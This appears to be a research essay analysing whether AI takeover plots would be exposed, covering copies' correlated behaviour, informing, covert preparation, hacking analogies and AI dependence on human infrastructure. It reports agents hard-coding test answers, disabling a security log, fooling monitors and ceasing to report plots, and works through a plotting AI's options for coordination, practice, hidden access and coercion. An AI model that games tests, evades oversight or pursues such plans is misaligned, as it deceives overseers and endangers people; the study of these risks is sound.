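A shared disposition could also work against the plotter. If the model tends to report plots, the first copy approached will probably report this one. Developers can test for this tendency by putting copies through the same situation thousands of times, which nobody can do with an army officer, although a model that recognises the test may behave differently in real use. A general can't be sure how a colonel will respond, but an AI plotter could predict its own response to an approach from another copy and use that as evidence of how the others would respond.

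How alike copies behave in practice seems to depend on the model. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave agents coding tasks in which one of the five tests contradicted the instructions, so no honest solution could pass them all. They ran 420 teams across seven models, each team with three copies of the same model and a scripted fourth member. None of the 360 agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated, while all 180 running on GPT-5.6 Sol did.

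DeepSeek V4 Pro's copies were less uniform. When the scripted teammate said nothing, 78 percent of them cheated. The share rose to 98 percent when the teammate announced that it had cheated, and fell to 45 percent when it said that it had left the faulty test failing and explained why. Some agents also adopted the cheating teammate's excuse. One DeepSeek agent told its user that it was following "the team's established practice", although its only evidence for this was the teammate's message. With models like this one, either a plotter or an honest copy might be able to change the other copies' disposition by speaking first.

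### Acting together without messages

If copies of an AI respond alike, they might coordinate without sending messages that people could intercept. Two friends who lose each other in a crowd may both go back to the entrance because each expects the other to do the same. Similar AIs might treat the same public event as the signal to act, as in Christiano's scenario of correlated failure.

Ozer and colleagues' experiment contains a simple case of copies acting alike without communicating. In it, 86 percent of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents had written the forbidden answer into their code by the time they first ran the tests. The scripted teammate had not posted anything by then, and these agents never read its message afterwards. They had no common plan, but they faced the same kind of task and made the same choice. However, each could cheat successfully on its own, so it didn't matter what the others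 did or when.

Timing would matter a lot in a takeover. Suppose 1,000 copies are waiting for a signal, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of mistaking an ordinary event for it. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one copy acts too early and alerts people. Even if the copies had identical dispositions, their mistakes would probably be at least partly independent, because they do different jobs and see different information. A plot without messages may therefore face little risk from informers and still become more likely to be exposed as the number of copies grows.

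Dividing up the work is harder still. If a plan has five roles and five copies each pick one at random, the chance that they fill all five is 5!/5⁵, or about 4 percent. If they reason identically from identical information, they all pick the same role. Fifty copies choosing at random would almost certainly fill every role, but about ten would attempt each one, so people would have much more to notice. Copies could instead divide the work by the jobs people had already given them, provided they all thought of the same rule. The agents in the July attack often duplicated each other's work even though they could send messages.

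Training copies to work as a team doesn't necessarily make them trust each other. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to run organisations of up to nine copies that shared a single reward. At several stages of training, they had groups of eight copies play three rounds of a stag hunt, which succeeded only if at least six chose the stag. The share choosing the stag fell from 98 to 56 percent as training went on. More agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed reward for not choosing it, but their reasoning didn't become more openly selfish.

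By the end, the groups succeeded in about half of the rounds. If each agent had chosen the stag independently with a probability of 56 percent, the groups would have succeeded in only about 24 percent of rounds. The copies' choices were therefore somewhat correlated, perhaps partly because the agents could see how earlier rounds had gone. But the groups still failed about half the time at a task that required no division of labour and had an obvious moment to act.

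### What people could find in the messages

Most plots that need a division of labour will probably need some communication. The July agents used an unsanctioned message board, which Wijk and colleagues could read almost in full afterwards. AIs trying to stay hidden would first have to find out which others were willing to help. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) found that some models could identify willing partners while under observation and others could not.

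People who have the agents' messages may still not understand them. Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, simulated a team of agents preparing software for release under a rule to keep a security log on. Agents switched it off in 503 of 2,400 decisions. In 61 percent of the 485 violations that Chidichimo could analyse, several messages each gave the agent enough reason to break the rule. When the most influential message was removed in these cases, the agent still broke the rule 93 percent of the time.

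A monitor that looks for one incriminating message could therefore miss how a group reaches a harmful decision, even when no agent is hiding anything. Removing whole sets of messages worked much better, cutting violations across all 485 cases from 98 to 9 percent. But this method starts from an action already under suspicion, and people looking for a secret plot may not know which action to examine.

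### Whether AI agents inform on each other

The experiment with the impossible coding tasks also tested whether agents would report a teammate's cheating. In a third of the teams, the scripted teammate announced that it had hard-coded the expected answer and that "everyone does it". Each agent later wrote a final report to its user. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the cheating in 87 to 97 percent of their reports, and the other models in 0 to 20 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents never opened the message, so their reports don't show what they would have done if they had known.

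Ozer and colleagues told half of the teams that a human auditor would read the team chat. The reporting rate was similar with an auditor (31 percent) and without one (29 percent), but agents told about the auditor were more likely to post about their own tasks, which the instructions forbade. Most posts pointed out the faulty test, and some addressed the team lead directly, so these agents may have treated the monitored chat as a way to reach a person.

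The agents rarely confronted the one that cheated. Two Claude Opus 5.5 agents urged it to tell its user what it had done, but most disapproval appeared only in the final reports. This would be bad for an AI plotting with its copies, because it might not find out that a copy had refused and reported it until people intervened.

A reporting rate of 90 percent would stop most plots very early. If three copies decided independently, all three would stay silent only once in 1,000 attempts. Even if they always made the same decision, nine plots in ten would be reported. But reporting was easy in this experiment because every agent had to write a report anyway, and the Claude agents had no cheating of their own to confess. The July agents did not have to write routine reports to a person.

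An agent that refuses to join a plot may still not report it. Zarov and colleagues built a scenario modelled on the July attack, in which other agents pressed the model's copies to take part. None of the copies joined at any stage of training. Early in training, at least one agent reported the attack to the people running the evaluation in 77 percent of runs. That share later fell to between 0 and 3 percent, and was zero by the end. For most of this time, agents in nearly every run still considered raising the alarm.

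In another scenario, the agents could take control away from a human committee. None did, but the share of runs in which an agent raised a concern with an independent inspector fell from 100 percent to at most 7 percent. In a third, engineers were asked to sign a falsified safety report. Almost all refused throughout, but the share who told the regulator fell from 68 percent to under 40 percent before largely recovering.

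Zarov and colleagues suggest that the model stopped reporting because training never rewarded it for contacting anyone outside the team, though their experiments don't establish this. The model is also much less capable than frontier models, and each result is based on 30 runs per stage. Still, a plot can go undetected despite many refusals if the agents who refuse don't report it. Estimates of the chance that an informer exposes a plot should therefore use the rate at which agents report plots, which may be far lower than the rate at which they refuse to join.

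AI agents can also abuse a reporting system by filing false reports. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, mixed well-behaved agents with badly behaved ones in three simulated settings and let them report each other for breaking the rules. Under the simplest system, any report removed the agent it named. In competitions between advertisers and between chatbot services, some of the bad agents filed false reports against their rivals, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. It worked better in a shared fishery, where the bad agents also benefited from reporting overfishing.

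Ye and Steinhardt got better results by tracking how reliable each agent's reports had been and increasing the penalty for repeated abuse. Their best design removed about half as many good agents while working equally well against bad ones. A defector could file false reports against an honest agent that was about to expose it, or hide a true report among many false ones. This would work less well if people investigated reports before acting on them, but that takes time when there are thousands of agents.

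### Borrowing from the fight against cartels

People have long had to break up secret agreements among companies. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the methods into penalties, rewards for informers, monitoring, changes to market rules, and oversight of decision-makers, and suggests versions of each for AI. For instance, a developer could take tools or communication channels away from agents that collude, or bar them from a system.

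Leniency is one of the main tools against cartels. The first company to confess escapes punishment, so every member has a reason to confess first. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues propose giving AI agents the same incentive, with the largest benefit for the earliest report.

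*Breaking the Secret* (2026) develops a related scheme for groups of robots and other AI agents that act in the physical world. The scheme rewards an informer and hides the informer's identity from the other agents and whoever manages the system. If the group has not yet carried out its plan, the informer must report it in advance to qualify. That is the right incentive for preventing a takeover, since a report afterwards might come too late.

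Offering immunity for exposing a plot works on companies because each cares about its own money. Copies of one model might share an aim and care little about which of them people punish. A copy that wanted the plot to succeed would lose more by exposing it than it could gain from immunity. Immunity is more promising when the plot includes models with different aims, or when each copy cares mainly about its own task.

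Penalties have a similar weakness. Idowu and colleagues point out that people can copy, alter or restart an agent very easily, which makes it unclear whether a slightly changed version should inherit the original's punishment. It is also hard to work out which agent was responsible for something a group did. A developer that runs all the copies on its own computers can avoid part of this problem by restricting every copy at once, but nobody can do that when the agents belong to many different companies.

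Using a mix of different models would help a defender guard against secret plots as well as against machines that might lie. Suppose one model writes a company's code and a different model, which has a 90 percent chance of reporting a plot, reviews it. Any plot that needed the reviewer's help would stay secret at most 10 percent of the time, no matter how similar the other participants were.

### Results that would favour each side

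Researchers could measure how similarly copies of an AI system decide by putting groups of them in the same believable plot many times. Suppose 30 percent of copies report the plot when tested one at a time. If copies decide independently, every member of a group of ten should keep quiet in about 3 percent of trials. If they all decide alike, the whole group should keep quiet in about 70 percent. A result near 3 percent would support the sceptics' view that large plots leak, while a result near 70 percent would mean that a plot's size offers people little protection.

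The sceptics' case would also be stronger if models from several developers reported plots as often as the Claude models reported cheating. The evidence would be strongest if the plotters were copies of the same model, if agents had to make an extra effort to contact a person, and if reporting meant failing their own task. The reporting rates would have to persist through later training, including training in teams.

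The case for worrying about AI takeover would be stronger if copies of a model could divide up a complicated job and carry it out at the right time without communicating. They would leave no messages to read, and none would have to approach a potential informer. A lasting fall in reporting among the most advanced models, like the one in two of Zarov and colleagues' scenarios, would also strengthen the case, especially if developers could not reverse it by rewarding reports.

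The number of agents a plot needs could matter as much as any of these results. The need to coordinate secretly would restrain a defector very little if ten agents were enough to do irreversible harm, but it would be a serious obstacle if the plot needed thousands of agents running on many different models.

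## How much an AI could prepare without being noticed

A plot that needs only a handful of agents has few potential informers, but those agents would still have to prepare. How much of the preparation people would notice depends on whether the agents were gathering knowledge, access or physical capacity.

Knowledge is the easiest thing for an AI to acquire unnoticed, because it learns most of what it knows in training, which its developer arranges and pays for. It could also work out parts of a plan without writing anything down. Complicated plans are harder to hide, at least for now. In early 2026 METR assessed the AI agents that four leading companies were using internally. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), the most advanced models still relied on reasoning in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so a developer that read this reasoning would probably notice a difficult plan.

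A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI to test the software that monitors the company's agents for serious misbehaviour. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR concluded that if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the planning almost immediately.

Access means accounts, passwords, permissions and software already in place on other people's machines. Systems often log its use, but a log helps only once somebody reads it, as Anthropic's late discovery of its models' break-ins shows. Access also lapses as people change passwords and fix flaws, so an AI that wanted to keep it for a year might have to renew it several times, adding to the record each time.

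Physical capacity leaves the most traces. Factories, robots and power stations need land, deliveries and permits, and people with no connection to the AI's developer would see them. An AI might acquire them openly through a business, but it could hardly hide their existence.

### Practising to live without people

Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argued that an AI planning to kill everyone would have to practise first. It would lose the people who keep its computers running, so it would need to test itself to be confident that it could replace them. Robots with hands as good as human hands wouldn't be enough. Most people can't do a chip engineer's job, because engineers learn much of it through apprenticeship and experience.

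Heninger thinks this practice would be much easier to detect than the intention behind it. People might never work out whether a superintelligent AI was lying about its aims, but they could probably tell whether it was making semiconductors or running its own electric grid. The AI could instead persuade or force skilled people to work for it while it learned, but those people live all over the world, and it would need the cooperation of everyone whose skills it lacked.

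The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and therefore wants to survive. Heninger accepts that an AI without such goals might destroy itself along with everyone else, but thinks it would have less reason to kill everyone.

One reader complained that Heninger had not tried to solve the problem from the AI's side and so had missed obvious ways to make it easier. For example, an AI might act first and learn some skills afterward, while the existing equipment still worked.

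The argument is also weaker for short plans. Suppose an AI has an 80 percent chance of getting a step right the first time and a 99 percent chance if it has practised, but each practice run might expose the whole plan. If the steps are independent, its overall chances are as follows.

| Steps in the plan | No practice | Practice with a 5% risk of exposure per step | Practice with a 20% risk of exposure per step |
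| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 51% | 83% | 50% |
| 10 | 11% | 54% | 10% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 29% | 0.9% |

Practising improves the AI's odds as long as the risk of exposure is below 1 − 0.80/0.99, or about 19 percent per step. If people would catch one practice run in five, a twenty-step plan has about a 1 percent chance of success whether the AI practises or not. A three-step plan has about an even chance without any practice. Running the world's chip industry would take far more than twenty unfamiliar steps, but disabling a network that the AI can already control might take three.

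An AI could also practise openly, as part of its job. Heninger mentions that people might ask an AI to show that it could recreate itself, for instance by designing von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves. He calls this an obviously dangerous request. More ordinary requests, which few people would have a reason to object to, could teach an AI some of the same skills. A chip maker might ask it to run a production line, and a power company might ask it to plan repairs or train maintenance robots.

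Work of this sort would still leave gaps in the AI's preparation. As long as human staff corrected its mistakes, it would not learn whether it could manage without them. Companies could widen the gaps by giving different parts of the supply chain to different models. An AI could practise many separate skills without arousing suspicion, but it would struggle to find an innocent reason to run the whole chain without people.

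### The trade-off that human attackers face

Human hackers also have to prepare in secret. The security researcher Maschmeyer argued in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that this forces them to trade off speed, intensity and control. Speed is how soon after its start an operation takes effect. Intensity combines how badly the operation affects each target with how many targets it reaches. Control covers the hackers' hold over the systems they have entered and their ability to produce the effects they want and no others.

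The trade-off arises because hackers work through systems that somebody else designed and can take back. If they hurry, they have less time to learn how a system works, so they make more mistakes. If they enter more systems, more victims might notice. If they want precise control, they need more time and usually have to limit the damage. Maschmeyer thinks hackers can maximise at most two of speed, intensity and control, and a gain in one usually means some loss in the others. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges, which combined intensity with control, took five years to develop.

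Maschmeyer tested the theory on five operations against Ukraine that he attributes to hackers sponsored by Russia.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Disrupted computers days before a presidential election | Staff restored service from backups within about 20 hours |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Cut off power to 230,000 people | Staff restored power within 6 hours |
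| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Cut off power from a substation near Kyiv | Staff restored power within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Destroyed data on a huge scale, including at unintended targets | Ukraine's economy suffered measurable damage |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Disrupted a small number of targets | The balance of power between the countries hardly changed |

The operation with the longest preparation caused the shorter of the two power cuts. By 2016 the hackers had built a tool that could, in theory, have damaged equipment permanently, but they made a basic mistake in addressing its commands. The grid's staff had also learned how to respond from the attack a year earlier, and they quickly switched to manual control.

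All the power companies involved in the 2015 power cut had discovered the intruders months earlier, but none had acted, much as OpenAI let its agents carry on after the June 2026 alert. Maschmeyer attributes the hackers' success mainly to luck.

NotPetya did the most damage after only six months of preparation. It spread by itself, and Maschmeyer attributes its reach to the hackers' loss of control over it. This supports his theory, since the hackers gained speed and scale but lost control, but it provides little reassurance about lasting harm.

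Five operations are a small sample, and one group, Sandworm, probably carried out four of them. Maschmeyer chose Ukraine because conditions there favoured the attackers, who knew the language and much of the technology. Their failures are therefore better evidence of the trade-off than failures in a harder setting would have been.

Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objected that the theory ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that any operation relying on secret exploitation faces the trade-off, and that such operations tend to work less well the more important and urgent the goal is. By that reasoning, they would be especially ill-suited to a takeover. An AI that waited for a war or a disaster before acting, as in Christiano's scenario, would also have to hurry unless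 it had already prepared its access.

However, the theory compares operations by attackers of similar ability. A better attacker might gain speed without losing intensity or control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed hours rather than months, although they never got what they were looking for. AI may weaken the trade-off by learning unfamiliar systems faster than people can, but it would still have to avoid alerting a growing number of victims as it spread.

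### Access that somebody notices, and access that lasts

Long preparation can be exposed by chance, as happened with XZ Utils, a free data-compression program included in many versions of Linux. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the program, won its maintainer's trust and gained the right to publish new versions. In February 2024 this person released a version with a hidden backdoor, which could have let whoever held the key run commands on a great many servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it by chance in late March after noticing that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. More than two years of preparation achieved almost nothing, because the backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux by then.

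Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state, kept its access for much longer, at least five years in some victims' networks. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and the FBI, lists communications, energy, transport and water organisations among the victims. The group's choice of targets didn't fit ordinary spying, so the agencies concluded with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt services, probably in a future crisis or war.

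The XZ backdoor changed the behaviour of a program that thousands of people were about to run. Even if each of them was very unlikely to notice, the chance that someone would was much higher. Volt Typhoon, by contrast, entered a limited number of organisations and did very little there beyond studying the networks and renewing its access. Some of its victims were small organisations with little capacity to look for intruders.

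The advisory reports five years of access only for some victims, so that duration should not be taken as typical. It shows that access can last that long, but not how often people find intruders sooner. If each hidden intruder had a 5 percent chance of exposure each month, the rate used earlier for waiting AIs, about 5 percent would remain hidden for five years. A group that broke into 100 networks could therefore expect to keep access to about five of them for that long.

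It is also unclear whether Volt Typhoon could have used its access to do what it wanted. In one confirmed case, it had reached one industrial control system and could have reached another. But after Sandworm found a way into the software that operators use to control the Ukrainian grid, it needed another fourteen months to learn how to cause a power cut. An intruder that does nothing is hard to detect, but it also doesn't find out whether its plan works. Heninger's argument about factories applies here on a smaller scale, because hackers can't be sure they can switch off a power grid until they try.

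An AI agent inside a company would start with an advantage over both groups, because its developer gives it access for its work. It could learn how the systems behave by doing that work, and might need to exceed its permissions only occasionally. Patient intruders like Volt Typhoon are therefore the closer comparison, provided the AI is as disciplined as they were.

### What current AIs could sustain

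METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses how far agents inside AI companies could get with a rogue deployment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that in February and March the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust. It also concluded that they could not have hidden one of significant size from an active company investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

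The agents had enough technical ability for some of the preparation. When progress was easy to check, they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting an opponent's moves. A long, secret preparation needs these skills most, so METR's findings suggest that in early 2026 agents were better at getting access than at keeping it. METR also found that agents often deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish hard tasks, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

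These conclusions assume that the company investigates. An agent that could not survive an active investigation might survive for weeks if nobody started one, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, which fits Cotra's August forecast.

The assessment was a pilot, and each company could withdraw without METR disclosing the withdrawal, or remove non-public details about itself. METR's need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions, including how hard it pushed back when they asked it to remove something. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that it thought were neither solid enough nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions and tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

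Anthropic publishes ratings of a related risk, that harmful actions by its models will lead to serious damage. In February 2026, its *Sabotage Risk Report* rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as very low but not negligible. Anthropic raised the rating for Claude Mythos Preview. For Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, the *System Card* (2026) again rates the risk as "very low, but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview".

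Anthropic left the rating unchanged for Opus 5 because the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, an earlier model with the same rating, and didn't seem to have more worrying tendencies. In tests of how well models can hide harmful actions from a monitor, Opus 5 did better than some recent models but worse than Mythos Preview. When Anthropic's staff used the model, fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its monitored responses involved an attempt to bypass restrictions or access a service without authorization. Anthropic judged that the model made these attempts to finish a user's task. The monitoring found no deliberate underperformance on tests and no long-term deception.

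Anthropic describes the risk as "very low" without giving a number, so readers can't tell whether it rose by a tenth or by a factor of ten. Anthropic based its rating for Opus 5 on a comparison with Fable 5, whose rating it had compared with that of Mythos Preview. If it misjudged Mythos Preview, the later ratings are probably wrong too. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* makes a similar criticism of an earlier card, arguing that some of its reassuring verdicts rest on comparisons that the card's own findings call into question, though it adds that this doesn't show the model was unsafe. Anthropic released Opus 5 on the day it finished identifying the break-ins by its earlier models, so the rating probably took little account of them.

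### When a half-prepared attempt does more harm

Incomplete preparation makes a takeover less likely, but it doesn't necessarily make an attempt less harmful. Suppose, using invented figures, that a well-prepared attempt has a 20 percent chance of a takeover and a 10 percent chance of failing but leaving permanent damage. A hurried attempt might have only a 2 percent chance of a takeover but a 25 percent chance of failing and leaving permanent damage, because the AI loses control of what it has started. A takeover is then ten times less likely, but q, the chance that people cannot reverse the outcome, falls only from 30 to 27 percent. NotPetya shows how a hurried operation can do more lasting harm than a careful one.

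The hackers who attacked Ukraine's election commission were also in a hurry. They overlooked the backups, and people undid their work within a day. Attacking backups and repair tools takes extra preparation, so a hurried defector is more likely to leave people the means to recover. If that cut the chance of permanent damage in the example to 5 percent, q would be only 7 percent. A rushed attempt is most dangerous when it spreads by itself and destroys things that people have no separate copies of.

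The harm an AI can do also depends on what it failed to prepare. An AI without factories and robots would struggle to hold on to power, but it could still destroy data or equipment. An AI that has access to systems but doesn't understand them well enough might cause effects it never intended, as NotPetya's makers did. Only a lack of access reliably limits both takeover and damage, because the AI can't damage systems it can't reach. Developers and infrastructure operators who want to lower q as well as p would therefore gain most by restricting what each AI can reach and checking for intruders who seem to be doing nothing.

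## Whether dependence on human-run infrastructure restrains an AI

Dependence on human-run infrastructure could restrain an AI even if nobody suspects it, whereas early exposure, secret coordination and partial preparation restrain an AI mainly because somebody might notice what it is doing. An AI that needs people to keep its computers running has a reason not to kill them, even if it could. How much this protects people depends on how long the AI needs them and on whether it could take control while they kept doing the work.

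### Why killing everyone could be suicide

Yudkowsky compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. Heninger replied in an essay for AI Impacts that people could lose such a conflict without the AI winning.

Heninger argues that AI depends on people for both electricity and hardware. People run the power plants that supply its computers, and make and install the plants' replacement parts. Heninger says a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most advanced AI, lasts about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Only a few companies can carry out each stage, and other organisations have struggled to copy their expertise. An AI that killed everyone would therefore lose its power and eventually its hardware, and could no longer pursue any long-term goals it had. An AI with such goals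 would first have to be sure that it could replace people, so Heninger expects it to rehearse.

The chip lifetime gives a rough idea of how fast an AI's computing power would shrink once production stopped. Suppose every chip lasts exactly L years. If the chips' ages are evenly spread, a share t/L of them will have failed after t years. A fast-growing fleet would last longer because most of its chips would be new. If production had been doubling every year, the share still working after t years would be

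(1 − 2^−(L−t)) ÷ (1 − 2^−L).

| Years without new chips | Even ages, 5-year life | Even ages, 7-year life | Doubling production, 5-year life | Doubling production, 7-year life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 86% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 40% | 57% | 77% | 94% |
| 4 | 20% | 43% | 52% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 29% | 0% | 76% |
| 6 | 0% | 14% | 0% | 50% |

Chips don't all fail at the same age, and an AI could make them last longer by running them gently. Even if it didn't, it would have several years to learn how to make more.

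The AI would have much less time to deal with the power supply than with failing chips. One online commenter expected electric grids to collapse within days of everyone's death and the AI to have no power after two weeks at most, but supported this only with links to other online discussions. Another thought that refuelling power plants could wait much longer, since most of the demand for electricity would disappear with the people. But even if the power lasted twenty weeks, it would run out before a fleet of chips whose ages were evenly spread had lost a tenth of them.

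### Getting by with less

A reader complained on the AI Impacts blog that Heninger had missed obvious ways around the problem, but agreed that an AI would need people for some time. The reader suggested imagining what someone with as much influence as the finance chief of a medium-sized technology company could do to help an AI keep running without people. The reply didn't list any answers.

In an online debate, one participant imagined that everyone had died except for a brilliant AI running on a single chip, with a solar panel and two robots under its control. The robots could collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres, and each new set would run another copy of the AI. Solar panels can work for 30 years, and the robots could repair each other. Restarting chip production would take a long time, but the AI could use simpler, slower machines that no company would find profitable.

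The other participant had assumed the grid would fail, and conceded that an AI with its own power could rebuild the supply chain, slowly and painfully. That makes the AI's task much smaller, because before acting it would need only one site with independent power, a stock of chips, and robots good enough to make repairs. Today's robots would still struggle with those repairs. Another commenter doubted that an AI could easily survive for more than a few years even if it controlled 10,000 robots of its choice from anywhere in the world.

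People would probably notice an AI building such a site for itself, but a company might build most of it for ordinary commercial reasons. The power supply is likely to take the longest. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* reports that a new AI data centre can be running within a year, while the energy infrastructure to supply it could take a decade.

Heninger thinks that killing everyone without a guaranteed means of survival would put the AI's future at an unacceptable risk. Whether the AI would agree depends on its alternatives. If it killed everyone now, it might have a 5 percent chance of surviving alone. If it instead hid for ten years while robots improved, its chance of staying hidden would be only about 0.2 percent at the 5 percent monthly exposure rate used earlier, so killing everyone would look like the better option. But an AI powerful enough to kill everyone could probably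 take control and keep people working, which would usually be better for it than killing everyone or hiding.

### How soon AI could do without people

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed self-sufficiency as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence", which people define in many ways. AIs would be self-sufficient when they could go on copying themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair their buildings and power plants, and to keep growing they would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon and make chips. They would need robots already in place to do this work, as well as the knowledge of how to do it. Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

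She debated this forecast with Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026). Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years below 10 percent, and the chance that it never arrives at 10 or 20 percent. His median forecast is fifty years.

Cotra and Lee disagree first about robots' bodies. Factories already make humanoid robots in the thousands or tens of thousands, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks this is mostly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough yet. Lee thinks the bodies are also far behind, particularly the hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers don't have the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train robots to use their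 hands. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, as many self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for what their cameras miss.

Dexterous hands may matter less than this suggests. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines to suit the robots, perhaps with bigger knobs.

He puts more weight on cost and repair. About six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots were delivering lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still uncommon. A human body can work for decades, but a humanoid robot would be uneconomic if its elbow motor wore out after a week.

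Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate robot production by doubling it every year, if the robots had adequate bodies. At that rate, factories that started at 10,000 robots a year would have made about 10 million after ten years, 100 million after 13 and a billion after 17. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots, so the two roughly agree on how fast production could grow. They disagree about when that growth would start, because Lee doesn't think anyone has a good enough prototype yet. They also disagree about how many robots an AI civilisation would need, which Cotra puts in the millions.

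Repair could change these figures a lot. If each robot lasted only a week, factories would have to build 520 million a year to keep 10 million working. At the same rate of growth, they wouldn't reach that output until the seventeenth year.

Another dispute is over how easily AIs could acquire the knowledge needed to make chips. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of people know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra expects AI companies to train their systems on this knowledge, since demand for chips is already straining the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and automation could help it expand. She also expects future AIs to be much better at learning an unfamiliar job by trial and error.

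Lee agreed that building more chip factories would be profitable, but wasn't sure that automating the work inside them would help much, because factories have probably automated most of their routine tasks already and the remaining work may depend on the knowledge that is hardest to pass on. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, argued that companies also have less reason to automate the production of some of the thousands of components and materials that chip factories rely on. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would do these jobs, so nobody would have to automate each one separately. Her forecast therefore depends heavily on robots that can handle work they were never specifically trained to do.

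Reaching self-sufficiency also wouldn't immediately remove an AI's reasons to keep people alive. In a later post for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls machines "adequate" in an industry once they can produce anything at all without people. They reach "parity" when removing the machines would slow the industry more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise without people. An AI that had only just reached adequacy in making chips and power would still lose most of its production if it killed everyone. But a patient AI might accept the loss, since production that fell by 95 percent and then doubled every year would recover in a little over four years.

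### Taking control while people keep working

Dependence on human-run infrastructure gives AIs a much stronger reason not to kill everyone than not to take over. AIs would have to be self-sufficient to survive human extinction, but to take over they would only have to make sure that enough people kept doing the necessary work. Cotra finds it plausible that AIs could keep firm control of the world while still relying on people for important physical tasks.

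How many people AIs would need is a separate question from when they could manage without any. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people. She asked Lee about a future in which millions of robots did most of the physical work and only thousands of people filled the gaps, wearing cameras and earpieces so that an AI could direct them. Lee agreed that AI could direct a workforce this way a decade or more before robots could replace it, if people were willing to cooperate. But he thought AI would need far more than thousands of people, and at first suggested tens of millions.

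His reason was that the work is spread across many places. A robot might do 99 percent of a job at a mine in Chile, but somebody would have to be there for the other 1 percent. The same goes for repairing cables on telephone poles or in crawl spaces. Lee said later in the conversation that he didn't know whether the total would be in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

An AI that depends on human-run infrastructure would find a small workforce easier to control than a large one. Cotra thinks that once only hundreds or thousands of people are essential to running the infrastructure, a few coerced or willing helpers could make a takeover much more likely. If tens of millions were essential, an AI would need the cooperation of workers in many countries, and large numbers of them could refuse, strike or sabotage equipment.

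Most infrastructure workers wouldn't have to know they were helping an AI. An AI that controlled a company could pay wages like any other employer, and a power station's staff might keep working because their families and hospitals needed electricity. It could also deceive managers about the purpose of a project. Coercion would be harder to hide, but it wouldn't require killing most people. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* describes a deliberately simple scenario in which an AI kills 1 percent of the population, or about 80 million people, and frightens the rest into submission.

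An AI could learn how to direct people from ordinary business work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note on how quickly AI could expand physical production, expects AI-directed human labour to come before fully automatic factories. An AI might watch workers through phones they carried and advise them as they worked. It could also reorganise whole factories and coordinate people on complicated projects. This would require better AI but not better robots, so it could spread fairly quickly if workers and regulators accepted it.

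Forethought estimates that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers might become twice as productive and their organisations three times as productive, and the number of manual workers might double as people left office jobs that AI had taken over. These factors multiply to twelve, which Forethought rounds down because the figures are so uncertain.

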